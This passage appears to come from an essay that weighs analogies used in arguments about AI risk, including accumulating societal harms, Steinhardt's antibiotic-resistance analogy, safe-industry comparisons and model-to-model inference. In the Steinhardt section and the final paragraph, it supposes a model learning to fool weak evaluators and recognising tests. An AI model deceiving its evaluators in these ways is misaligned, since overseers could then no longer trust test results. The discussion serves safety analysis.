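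Kolt and colleagues' point about connections also holds without any exact law. They expect less severe risks from AI systems with few connections. A power cut can take down internet services, which can cause further power cuts. Similarly, a defect in one widely used AI model can affect every product built on it. Regulators can investigate this by finding out which services depend on which models.

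### Risks that build up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the usual "decisive" view, an extremely capable AI causes a sudden disaster. On the "accumulative" view, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost trust in institutions weaken society over time, until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse.

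This hypothesis assumes that society fails to repair the damage between shocks, that it collapses past some threshold, and that the collapse would be permanent. An analogy with other fragile systems can't establish any of these assumptions. Kasirzadeh suggests ways to estimate critical thresholds, including historical trends and expert consensus, but doesn't estimate any.

The same yearly harm can be tolerable or fatal, depending on how fast people repair it. Suppose society's resilience sits on an imaginary scale of 100, AI removes 5 points a year, and people restore a fixed share of whatever is missing each year. If they restore 20 percent, the loss levels off at 5/0.20, or 25 points. If they restore only 4 percent, the loss heads for 125 points, which is more than the whole scale. We can't learn the rate of repair for democratic institutions from ecosystems or financial markets.

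Two conclusions are reasonable even without a critical point. The first is that harms should be examined together, because a regulator that examines disinformation and cyberattacks separately could miss that a confused public responds worse to a cyberattack. The second is about the direction of the effect: a society with weaker institutions is likely to handle most shocks less well.

Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adopts the same division for risks that arise as society comes to rely on AI. It lists mass unemployment, concentrated power and growing human dependence on AI among the accumulative risks. The division is useful for sorting risks, but it isn't evidence that they add up to a collapse.

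### Remedies borrowed from other systems

Steinhardt's essay on why complex systems are hard to control concludes that neural networks will be too, and also gives practical advice. Some of that advice depends much less on the analogy than the conclusion does, and readers can judge each piece by how it is supposed to work.

A low dose of antibiotics leaves some bacteria alive, and the survivors can evolve resistance. From this, Steinhardt infers that developers shouldn't start training a model with error-prone evaluators and bring in better ones later, because the model could learn to fool the weak evaluators and then gradually improve its deception.

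Bacteria and neural networks are very different, but both cases involve rewarding partial success at getting past a defence. Developers can test whether this similarity matters by training copies of a model that differ only in the order they face weak and strong evaluators. Until someone does, the analogy is a good reason to run the experiment. A clear result would support a claim about the direction of the effect, at least for similar models.

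Another recommendation is to use a variety of AI models, since different models are less likely to share a fault and might check one another. But Steinhardt notes that different goals could also combine to produce worse behaviour overall, so we can't tell from the analogy whether variety helps on balance. The case for variety is strongest for simple defects, because a fault in only one model is unlikely to make both fail.

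### Reassuring analogies

The same standard applies to arguments that AI is safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the safety record of other dangerous industries, which is at least a reason to examine whether AI companies follow the same design principles. Saying that a particular principle would make AI safer is a claim about direction, and requires evidence that the principle works on systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

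The claim that AI will be as safe as those industries is a claim about the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that probability is 2 percent if AI shares whatever has kept them safe and 10 percent if it doesn't. With a 0.2 probability of a shared cause, the forecast is 8.4 percent. Evidence as weak as the straight line lowers it to 7.8 percent, while evidence as strong as the collapse lowers it to 3.6 percent. People should give little weight to a superficial resemblance, whether it is a reassuring one to a safe industry or an alarming one to a sandpile.

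Calling an AI system "safe enough to ignore" or "too dangerous to build" is a claim that its risk is below or above some level. Either claim requires more evidence than advice to keep checking does.

The claim that AI progress must level off, as other kinds of growth have, is another example. Growth that needs physical resources can't continue forever, but we can't infer from this when AI progress will level off, and a limit above the level at which AI becomes dangerous wouldn't prevent the danger.

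The most important reassuring analogy is probably between one AI model and the next. If a model behaves well, developers may expect its successor to do so too. This is reasonable if the two have similar abilities, training and uses, because whatever caused the good behaviour is then likely to carry over. But if the new model can recognize tests that the old one couldn't, Hesse's condition about critical differences fails, and the old results no longer justify expecting the new model to behave well.
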